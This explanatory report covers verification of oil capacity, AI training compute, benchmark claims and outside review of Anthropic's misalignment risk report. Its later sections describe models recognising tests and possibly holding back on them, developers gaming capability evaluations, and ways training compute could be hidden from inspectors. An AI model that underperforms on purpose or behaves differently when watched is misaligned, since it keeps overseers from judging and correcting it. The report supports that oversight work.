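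OPEC+ planned to set every member's quota at the same percentage of its capacity, the business newsletter Enterprise reports, citing Bloomberg. A country therefore gains from a high capacity assessment, just as it once gained from high reserves. Iraq says it can produce 5.2 million barrels a day. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that the consultants put its capacity at 4.9 million, although Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* gives 5 million. If quotas were 80% of capacity, using Iraq's figure instead of 4.9 million would raise its quota by 240,000 barrels a day, worth about $6 billion a year at $70 a barrel.

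Iraq challenged the assessment before the group met on 29 November 2026, and Kazakhstan also thought its own figure was too low. News reports described the outcome as a postponement, but the official statement was more ambiguous. The members decided to "endorse the outcome" of the assessment as a reference for 2027 baselines, as quoted in Sputnik's *Several OPEC+ States to Hold Extra Consultations to Assess Output Capacity* (2026), and gave countries that wanted further talks with the consultants until the end of March 2027. The assessment has not yet changed anyone's quota. OPEC+ intends to make its decision on 6 June 2027, or earlier if the market allows. Russia's deputy prime minister, Alexander Novak, said in early December that existing quotas would continue into 2027 for the time being, according to Sputnik's *Current OPEC+ Quotas Presently Set to Remain in Effect Next Year* (2026).

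OPEC+ had other reasons to wait. The wars in Iran and Ukraine had disrupted production. In *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026), Jorge Leon of the consultancy Rystad Energy told AFP that every country producing less than expected could credibly call its shortfall temporary. Many quotas were not limiting output anyway. Waters reports in *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas* that Rystad expected the 17 members with quotas to produce about 32.3 million barrels a day in early 2027, against a combined limit of 34.45 million. The baselines would matter more if the group had to cut production.

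OPEC+ also has little power over a member that rejects its figure, because the member can leave. Alberta's regulator, by contrast, can make a company correct its report. Angola left OPEC in a quota dispute, and the UAE left in May 2026. Iraq had warned that it might leave too, although its oil ministry later denied any such plan. Even if the consultants are independent of Iraq, their estimate can still be renegotiated, because OPEC+ commissioned it and needs Iraq to stay. Under the original timetable, the consultants are due to start the 2028 assessment in March 2027, when members may still be arguing about the 2027 one.

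## Checking reported training compute

Tanker trackers can test a country's reported oil output without seeing its wells. Outsiders can sometimes test an AI developer's compute figure in a similar way, because they can calculate it either from the model's size and the amount of training data or from the chips used to train it. If a developer publishes enough information for both calculations, the results should roughly agree.

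### Two formulas

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token in the training data, the model predicts what comes next, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The training program then works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about four more. So:

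Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula ignores some smaller computations, such as those that relate distant parts of a long text to each other. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's research centre, and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of only about 6%.

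The other formula counts what the chips did:

Training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves. It is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish.

### Checking DeepSeek-V3

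The Chinese developer DeepSeek published unusually complete figures for DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token, so only those count. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, which is about 57 days on its cluster of 2,048 chips. Dividing the compute by the time gives the speed at which each chip must have worked:

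3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (2.788 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 330 trillion operations per second

The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. If the H800 is as fast at arithmetic, DeepSeek achieved about 33% of the 16-bit peak or 17% of the 8-bit peak. It used both formats, so its true utilisation was probably between the two. A utilisation of 33% is ordinary, and the slower connections could explain 17%, so DeepSeek's numbers are plausible.

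This check would expose a large error. If all 671 billion parameters had been active, each chip would have needed to perform about 5,900 trillion operations per second, three times its 8-bit peak. But the check could miss a smaller false report. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as many tokens as it reported, each chip would have performed about 660 trillion operations per second, a plausible 33% of the 8-bit peak. Outsiders can count the parameters because DeepSeek released the model, but only DeepSeek knows the number of tokens and chip-hours. A dishonest company could choose false values for both that agree with each other.

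DeepSeek's widely quoted cost of about $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3 is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It covers only the final training run, not salaries or earlier research, experiments and failed runs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that it also excludes the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model whose outputs were partly used to train V3. The figure may well be accurate for the final run, but it is far too low as the cost of developing the model.

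### What counts as training

The same problem affects compute totals, so regulators need to define what developers must count. In its guidelines for the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Casper et al. wrote their principles mainly to prevent evasion and would have developers count more.

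| Activity | European guidelines | Casper's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run and fine-tuning (later training on selected examples) | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including rejected samples | Count |
| Training of an open model used as a starting point | Count | Leave out, unless the developer recently released it itself |
| Training of a "teacher" model | Leave out | Count |
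| Discarded training runs | Leave out | Count |
| Repeating operations to save memory | Leave out | Count |
| Safety work | Leave out tests, count training | Leave out if it does not also improve capabilities |

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. Suppose a developer generates 100 answers, keeps the best 10 and trains a model of the same size on them. Generating an answer takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes six. Generating the 100 answers therefore takes 200 units of compute, and training on the 10 takes 60. Under the European Commission's rule the total is 260 units, but the six-operation formula alone would give 60.

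Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, can widen this gap. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues report that it used about 540 times as much compute to choose each move as to learn from it. A developer that counted only the learning would omit almost all of the compute. The European guidelines do let developers leave out the training of separate "reward models", which score the attempts.

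The strongest disagreement is about distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and generating its answers and training the student took another 3 × 10^24. The student's total is 3 × 10^24 under the European guidelines, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Casper and colleagues would count 5.3 × 10^25. They warn that developers could otherwise use distillation to make a capable model seem to have used little compute. They supported the Commission's draft guidelines, which they describe as counting the teacher's compute, but the final version leaves it out.

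Counting a teacher model's compute toward its student's total has drawbacks too. If one teacher above the threshold trained twenty small students, every student would exceed the threshold, even one that could do very little. Erben and colleagues add that nobody can reliably work out how much of a student's ability comes from its teacher's training, and a developer that uses another company's model may not know how much compute went into it. A regulator could leave the teacher's compute out of the total but require the developer to disclose it. Casper and his co-authors propose an itemised report that would help with this by listing each activity, its compute and the reason for any exclusion.

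If a developer trains three models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, releases the best and discards the others, the European guidelines appear to count only the compute used for the released model. This makes sense if compute is meant to indicate that model's abilities, because that model learned nothing directly from the other two. But it also gives developers a reason to describe useful work as a failed experiment, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference.

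Under the guidelines, developers need not count operations that chips repeat to save memory. They must count every other operation equally, whether it uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

Safety training is harder to classify. Casper and co-authors would exempt it if it doesn't make the model more capable, so that developers have no reason to do less of it. Erben and co-authors oppose such exemptions because the same technique often makes a model both safer and more capable.

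The European Commission allows an error of 30% in either direction and lets developers choose their method, as long as they document their assumptions. A model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore have taken 1.04 × 10^25, over the threshold. The margin is three times the 10% that SPE's standards allow between an oil company's estimate and its auditor's, but it may still be too narrow. Erben and their co-authors found that the two formulas' results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average for 23 models with enough published data. A developer that reports the lower result could be outside the margin if the higher one is correct.

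Casper and his co-authors also suggest a separate threshold for cost, since a developer could replace machine-written training data with human-written data, which costs more but takes no compute to produce. Invoices are easier to audit than counts of computing operations, but it is hard to decide which costs to include, as the $5.6 million figure shows. Computing also gets cheaper every year, so the threshold would need regular adjustment.

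### What a regulator could check

A regulator could begin by asking for both calculations, as Erben and colleagues recommend. They suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a false report. This threshold is lenient, because honest estimates usually agree to within a factor of two. Comparing the calculations only tests whether the developer's numbers are consistent, so the regulator also needs evidence from the computers or from other companies to find out whether the numbers are true.

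| Evidence | What it can detect | What it misses | Trade secrets at risk | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills and chip sales | More chips or chip-hours than declared | What the chips were doing | Few, mainly the size and timing of runs | Yes, if the regulator can get the records |
| Power use | Heavy computing at a site that declared little | Whether the work was AI training | Few | Yes, for rough checks |
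| Workload logs | Chip use that does not match the declaration | Logs that the owner has altered | How efficiently the company trains | Yes, if the developer cooperates |
| Re-running part of the training | Training steps that did not happen as described | Training that nobody declared | The model, data and code, without a secure facility | Only in limited experiments |
| Accounting for all chip-hours | Undeclared work at a known data centre | Work elsewhere, and small gaps | Potentially everything the site runs | No |

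### Bills, meters and logs

Cloud companies' billing records would help expose a developer that hides chip-hours, but they give only a rough estimate of compute. If a regulator had only a bill for DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours, the run could have taken between about 2 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on the number format and on utilisation between 20% and 60%. The regulator could not tell from the bill alone whether the model was above the European threshold.

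Bills also help less when the developer and the cloud company are the same business, as at Google. A developer could also split a training run between several providers, none of which would see all of it. Chip makers could report large sales, which would put an upper limit on the computing a buyer could have done, but wouldn't show how much went into one training run, because a company uses its chips for years and for many purposes.

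Electricity use gives a separate estimate of chip-hours. If each chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, 2.788 million chip-hours would use about 3.9 million kilowatt-hours. A meter reading twice as high would need an explanation, but it could be an innocent one, such as weather simulations or other power-intensive computing. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify such work as AI training.

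Software can help tell them apart by analyzing power use, network traffic and chip activity together. In tests that Ansari cites, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody had systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work. Even that accuracy could produce many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 computing jobs are training runs and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag about 95 jobs, half of which would not be training.

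Detailed logs come closer to measuring the operations directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, power and data transfers, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, so a dishonest owner might be able to change the readings. Logs from large clusters are also hard to manage because hardware fails often, about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster. Averages are easier to review but could hide a group of chips running a different workload.

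More secure counters would need new hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors its work. The processor could certify that a model took less than a given amount of compute without revealing the exact figure. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely enough, so regulators would have to wait at least five and a half years after work began.

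### Re-running part of a training run

During training, developers regularly save snapshots of the model. An inspector could pick two consecutive snapshots at random, repeat the training between them with the same data and code, and check whether the result matches the second snapshot. The inspector would have to allow for small differences, because chips do not always produce exactly the same results.

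If a developer has falsified 50 of a training run's 1,000 equal-length segments, an inspector who repeats 50 randomly chosen segments has about a 93% chance of finding at least one false one. The check would use 5% of the original compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 139,000 chip-hours, or $280,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price.

A developer could understate its compute without falsifying any segment. It could train a model for a month, present the result as an untrained model and declare only the second month of training, and every declared segment would pass. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists defences against tricks like this, such as making the developer start from random numbers that the inspector can verify. Inspectors could also require the training data to be in random order and test whether the model remembers best what it supposedly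 saw last. A random order is impossible in some reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training data as it goes, so the defences are weakest for a method that can use a lot of compute.

Repeating the training also exposes the company's most valuable secrets. Baker and his co-authors suggest using a secure computing site guarded by both parties. The developer could bring in its model and data, but only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", could leave. Such sites would still have to be built, and Baker and his co-authors consider the methods for detecting fake training records unfinished.

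### Accounting for every chip-hour

Re-running a declared training run cannot reveal a second, undeclared one. To find that, an inspector would have to get the developer to declare everything the data centre did, including answering users and running experiments, and check whether the declared work added up to the chips' total use.

Even a small share of unaccounted chip-hours could be enough for a large training run. A data centre with 100,000 chips provides 876 million chip-hours a year. If the inspector can account for 95% of them, the remaining 44 million would be enough to train DeepSeek-V3 about 16 times. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, they would provide about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the European threshold. Finding undeclared data centres is a separate problem.

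The total can also add up when the declaration is false, for example if a developer reports training as answering users. The inspector would have to repeat a sample of the supposed answers and check that the chips could have produced them in the time and with the power declared. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for jobs that ran unnecessarily slowly, since a developer might exaggerate the work involved to conceal something else. This is difficult because chips can run at below 1% to around 90% of their peak speed, and no simple measurement shows where in that range they ran.

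Another approach is to record the data that passes between chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, argues that total training compute is too coarse a measure to reveal covert work. It proposes devices on network cables that would give an inspector a digital fingerprint of the traffic but not its contents. The inspector could later choose records at random for examination in a sealed facility, where the fingerprints would reveal any changes to the records. The system is meant to use existing components, but it is still a design.

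### Does compute still indicate capability?

Verifying training compute would be less useful if compute no longer indicated what a model can do. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and capability was becoming unpredictable and that smaller models often outperformed larger ones. Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, which took less than a tenth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, as an example of developers getting more capability from less compute.

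A small amount of additional training can also improve a model's performance substantially. In one experiment they describe, a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a school mathematics test after fine-tuning that used about 2% of its original training compute. Developers can also let a finished model work longer on each question, which may improve its answers without adding to its training compute.

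Erben and co-authors reply that a compute threshold only has to identify the models that need closer examination. Models trained with more compute still tended to perform better across many tasks, although compute was a poor predictor of performance on any single task. Developers had also tended to spend their efficiency gains on larger runs, and the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2018 to 2024. Developers also know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, but they can measure benchmark scores only afterwards and could train a model to score badly on purpose.

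This is a good argument for using compute to find the largest new models and for raising the threshold as those models grow; the study recommended 10^26 FLOP. The argument does not justify treating models below the threshold as harmless, and the EU can classify such models as posing systemic risk on other grounds. The threshold would fail even at its main purpose if developers stopped training larger models and kept improving old ones with additional training that uses little compute. Erben and their co-authors acknowledge this possibility but saw no sign of it in 2025.

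They also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This check needs no access to a developer's data centre or trade secrets. But it can't distinguish a company that has found a more efficient method from one that has hidden half its training compute, so the regulator would still need the chip records.

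## Checking reported benchmark results

To find models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, a regulator needs test scores it can compare. But a benchmark score depends on how the tester ran the model as well as on the model itself.

### What makes scores comparable

In September 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes AI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. It used two harnesses, the software that passes a task to the model and carries information from one step to the next. With the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness, called Provider Adapter, also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost for each, at several settings for how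 much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

All eight scores are genuine results for the same model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the 99.9%. That may be the right number for a customer who will use a similar harness, but anyone comparing models from different companies needs to know that each was tested under the same conditions.

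A benchmark score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five. A developer could honestly report either figure. The higher figure is useful in mathematics if a computer can check each proof and pick out a correct one. It is less useful in medicine, where a patient given five different answers may not know which to believe.

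Besides the model's version, instructions and tools, testers need to record how much computing or money they spent on each question. Even academic researchers often leave such details out. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audited 12,668 papers that tested AI systems. Some of these papers tested systems with an optional reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. Only 21.2% of those papers reported whether the mode was on.

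Leaked questions can raise a score even when all these conditions match. Suppose a model can work out 40% of a test's questions, but has memorised the answers to 30% of them from its training data. It will score 30% plus 40% of the remaining 70%, or 58%.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI, which created the test, published its own results on 18 April 2025 and found that o3 scored about 10%.

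BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes three possible explanations from Epoch AI. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, let the model do more computing on each question, or tested it on a different set of problems. An earlier version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, and Epoch AI used a later one with 290. The model may also have changed, since OpenAI announced its score four months before Epoch AI published its result.

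The difference in problem sets probably explains only part of the gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the later set included all the earlier problems, those 45 answers would give o3 a score of 16% even if it had failed every added problem. Most of the remaining difference would have to come from the harness, the amount of compute or the version of the model.

Epoch AI's score contradicted OpenAI's headline figure but matched a lower bound that OpenAI had also included in its December results.

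Epoch AI was not a fully independent tester, because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the funding. Our World in Data notes that OpenAI also has exclusive access to some of the problems. Outsiders cannot rule out that OpenAI trained o3 on them, though the access alone does not show that it did. Epoch AI did publish a result that embarrassed OpenAI, which is some evidence of independence.

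### Meta's Llama 4 and the leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released the Llama 4 family of models. One of them, Maverick, came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Visitors to the leaderboard ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

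The version of Llama 4 Maverick that came second on LMArena was not the one Meta had released. Meta described it in small print as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. Meta had also labelled it "experimental", but many users assumed it was the public model. When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Wiggers in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Meta denied cheating and said its experimentation was normal, Shapiro reported for AI News.

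*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private models on the leaderboard in the month before the release. LMArena published scores only for publicly available models, so a developer could test many variants, release the one with the best score and never disclose the others. American oil companies can similarly commission a reserves audit and withhold a bad result.

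Choosing the best of many scores produces an advantage even when the models are identical, because each score depends partly on which voters happen to see the model. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The error margins were roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies, the best score would be about 22 points too high on average.

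Meta's variants were presumably not identical, and Singh and colleagues could not see their private scores, so outsiders don't know how much Meta gained. The study also reports its simulation results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes arrive. It adds that any developer may test privately, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

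LMArena also points out that the error margins of the two identical copies overlap, so their scores are not meaningfully different. This is correct, but a developer allowed to publish the higher of two equivalent scores still benefits from chance. The argument about new votes is stronger, though those votes do not help readers who see the ranking on the day a model comes out. LMArena partly accepted this point and promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and to allow perhaps three private variants at a time.

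They also argued that the leaderboard gave large developers useful training data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had together received about 40% of the leaderboard's data. When they raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model trained this way can improve without memorising any questions, by learning what kinds of questions and answers to expect. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters.

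Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the study's authors worked for Cohere, which had submitted its own models to the leaderboard, and LMArena was responding to criticism of its main product.

### How many claims can outsiders check?

*From Claim to Check*, a 2026 audit by Chaudhury, covered 61 claims about performance, reliability and safety in 16 public documents from 12 developers. Chaudhury scored each claim on a six-part scale for whether a reader could validate it from the information released alongside it. Only 21%, about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete test descriptions, and no access to what an outsider would need to repeat the test.

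OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent" model is ambiguous. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scored the model 61 on an index that combines several tests, level with its predecessor and 5 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. This does not disprove OpenAI's claim, which does not specify a test. A claim of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a named harness is much easier to check.

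Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and the 21% should not be treated as an industry average. The audit covers about four claims per document, so a different choice of claims could have changed the result considerably. Even a random sample of 61 would leave an uncertainty range of roughly 13% to 33%. The standard is also strict. An outsider who runs the model may be able to check claims that its documents do not support, and even claims that nobody can verify may be true.

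A second 2026 audit, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, covered more claims and used a different scale. It examined 412 claims in 68 model descriptions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. It rated 38.1% of all claims as well supported, but only 26.3% of safety claims. Another 28.1% of safety claims had no support. The two audits measured different things, so the gap between 21% and 38.1% does not mean that one group of documents was better. Both audits found that readers cannot check most claims from the documents alone.

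### Tests that models have outgrown

By late 2026 the best models had nearly perfect scores on several difficult tests. OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest section of a revised FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench. Once models score this high, a test can no longer show which model is better or how much the next one has improved.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon of the best models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded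 that abilities useful for AI research were growing quickly but becoming harder to measure.

The time horizon has no fixed maximum, but METR needs long enough tasks to measure it. If its longest tasks take 16 hours and a model completes nearly all of them, the model's horizon is probably longer than 16 hours, but METR cannot tell from the results whether it is 20 or 60. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes this problem with an earlier set of tasks. METR, where Cotra works, estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to calibrate. Timing five experts on one 30-hour task takes 150 hours of skilled work, and METR has often had to guess how long people would need.

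*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, tested how much those guesses matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. The horizons were less reliable, since a plausible systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the reported horizon were 10 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. This makes METR's trend more useful to a regulator than a rule that applies to any model with a horizon above, say, 20 hours.

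Tasks that require judgement are harder still to score. In one METR test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff rated the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff judged none of them useful. Another tester might have rated them differently, while anyone with the answer key should get the same result on a mathematics test.

Researchers can also test models on problems that nobody has solved. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were open as of August 2026. Each model had $300 to spend on each problem, received no human help, and had to write a proof or disproof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

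The fixed list partly addresses the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes in research mathematics but not its failures. If a company announces three solved problems, readers need to know whether the model tried five or five hundred. A fixed list does not show how much of a solution the model found in earlier papers, because a new proof may combine published results.

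GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on one mathematics test and 3% on another, which also shows how much a score depends on what the test measures. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* advises policymakers to ask what a developer claims, what it tested and what evidence connects the two. The 98% score is good evidence that the model can solve very hard problems with known answers, but it would be poor evidence that the model can solve most open problems for $300.

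### Why a failed test proves little

The 3% is not an upper limit on what AI can do in mathematics either. An OpenAI system had already disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known open problem, in May 2026. GPT-6 Astra failed on 66 problems using one harness and a budget of $300 per problem. It might have solved more with a larger budget or with guidance from a mathematician.

The ARC-AGI-3 results show how large the error can be. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% with the standard harness and 98.4% with the other one. A tester who had only the first score might have concluded that the model could not play most of the games well.

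A test can also miss an ability by chance. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 3% of the time, it has a 54% chance of failing 20 attempts in a row. A criminal who lets it try 100 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. After 20 failures, a tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 14%.

A developer that wants a low score on a test of dangerous skills can therefore get one without falsifying anything, by using a weak harness, a small budget and few attempts, then reporting the result accurately. Models may also behave differently when tested. METR reported in November 2026 that recent models were increasingly able to tell tests of their behaviour from tests of their abilities, often because the setting looked fake. A model that recognises a test could hold back on it, though recognising the test doesn't mean that it will.

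Some reported AI failures are out of date. *Frontier Lag* found that the median paper it examined had tested a model that trailed the best of its time by more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet trails Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who takes such a paper as evidence of what AI cannot do may be wrong even on the day it is published.

A negative result is more convincing if the testers tried several harnesses, gave the model extra training on similar tasks, and raised the budget until the score stopped improving. They should report the harnesses, training and budget they used alongside the result. An oil company that drills one dry well learns about that spot and perhaps its surroundings, but needs more wells before it can rule out the field. A success is easier to interpret, because a model that completes a task once without cheating or a leaked answer can do it at least some of the time.

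### Re-testing and held-back questions

Independent re-testing works best when only one condition changes. LMArena could put the released Maverick on the same leaderboard as the experimental one, so the difference between the models was the obvious explanation for the drop in rank. With o3, the problems, the harness, the amount of computing and the model may all have changed. Epoch AI's test showed what o3 could do in Epoch AI's setup, but not whether OpenAI's 25.2% had been accurate in December. To check that, Epoch AI would have needed the original version of the model and a full description of OpenAI's test.

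To detect a leak, a tester needs questions that the developer has never seen, because a model that has memorised the answers will do equally well if re-tested on the leaked questions. Suppose a model scores 80% on 200 public questions and 60% on 200 private ones of equal difficulty. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large, so the model has probably seen the public questions or very similar ones. The comparison needs enough questions of both kinds. The hardest section of FrontierMath originally had 48 private problems and only two public ones, so solving both public problems would have been almost no evidence of memorisation.

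Test questions are also hard to keep private. A tester who uses a developer's online service has to send the questions to the developer, who could save them for training. The tester could write new questions each time, but would then have to show that they were as hard as the old ones. Running the model on the tester's own computers would protect the questions, but the developer would have to hand over the model.

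## Outside review of AI safety testing

A developer can also keep its model in-house and have outside testers work on its premises. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, sends staff into AI companies and reviews the companies' written arguments that their models are safe enough. On 20 October 2026, it published a review of part of Anthropic's latest risk report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but thought the report was a poor basis for that conclusion.

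### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic published the 186-page report in August 2026, covering February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post written for security specialists. One section deals with misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", after rating it "very low" in its previous report. The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight parts:

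| Subject | Anthropic's claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Covert capabilities | Models are unlikely to have strong ones |
| 2. Known misalignment | Expected harm is low |
| 3. Unknown, severe misalignment in all situations ("pervasive") | Very unlikely |
| 4. Unknown, severe misalignment in some situations only | Expected harm is low |
| 5. Safeguards against known or situational misalignment | Likely to mitigate catastrophic harm |
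| 6. Safeguards against unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm |
| 7. Anthropic's analysis of how harm could happen | Sufficient |
| 8. Misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose | Risk is low |

The claims are meant to support one another. For example, Anthropic is only fairly hopeful about its safeguards against pervasive misalignment, but it thinks such misalignment is very unlikely.

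That third claim rests on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, how Anthropic trained the new models, and tests of their behavior. Taken separately, two of these led Anthropic to call pervasive misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic reached "very unlikely" only by combining all four, and that conclusion is weaker if they could all be wrong for the same reason.

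Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned before testing. It then passes three tests. Each test misses a misaligned model half the time and never fails an aligned one. If the tests' errors are independent, a misaligned model passes all three one time in eight, and the chance that this model is misaligned falls to 1.4%. If a misaligned model that passes one test always passes the others, the chance falls only to 5.3%. Errors could be correlated in the same way across the ten oil fields with a shared geological model.

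A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. This was METR's (2026) main reservation about an earlier Anthropic report, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations in the new one.

### Why METR agreed with the conclusion

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their position was like that of an oil auditor who accepts a company's reserve total but doubts the method used to estimate it.

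A conclusion based on limited capabilities does not last long, because developers are trying to increase those capabilities. If the best models' time horizon doubled every four months, as METR found on its original tasks, it would have grown about 1.7-fold between mid-July, the date of the newest models in the report, and the publication of the review. A longer time horizon does not by itself make a model dangerous, but the argument has to be made again for each stronger model. By 22 September METR had already published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

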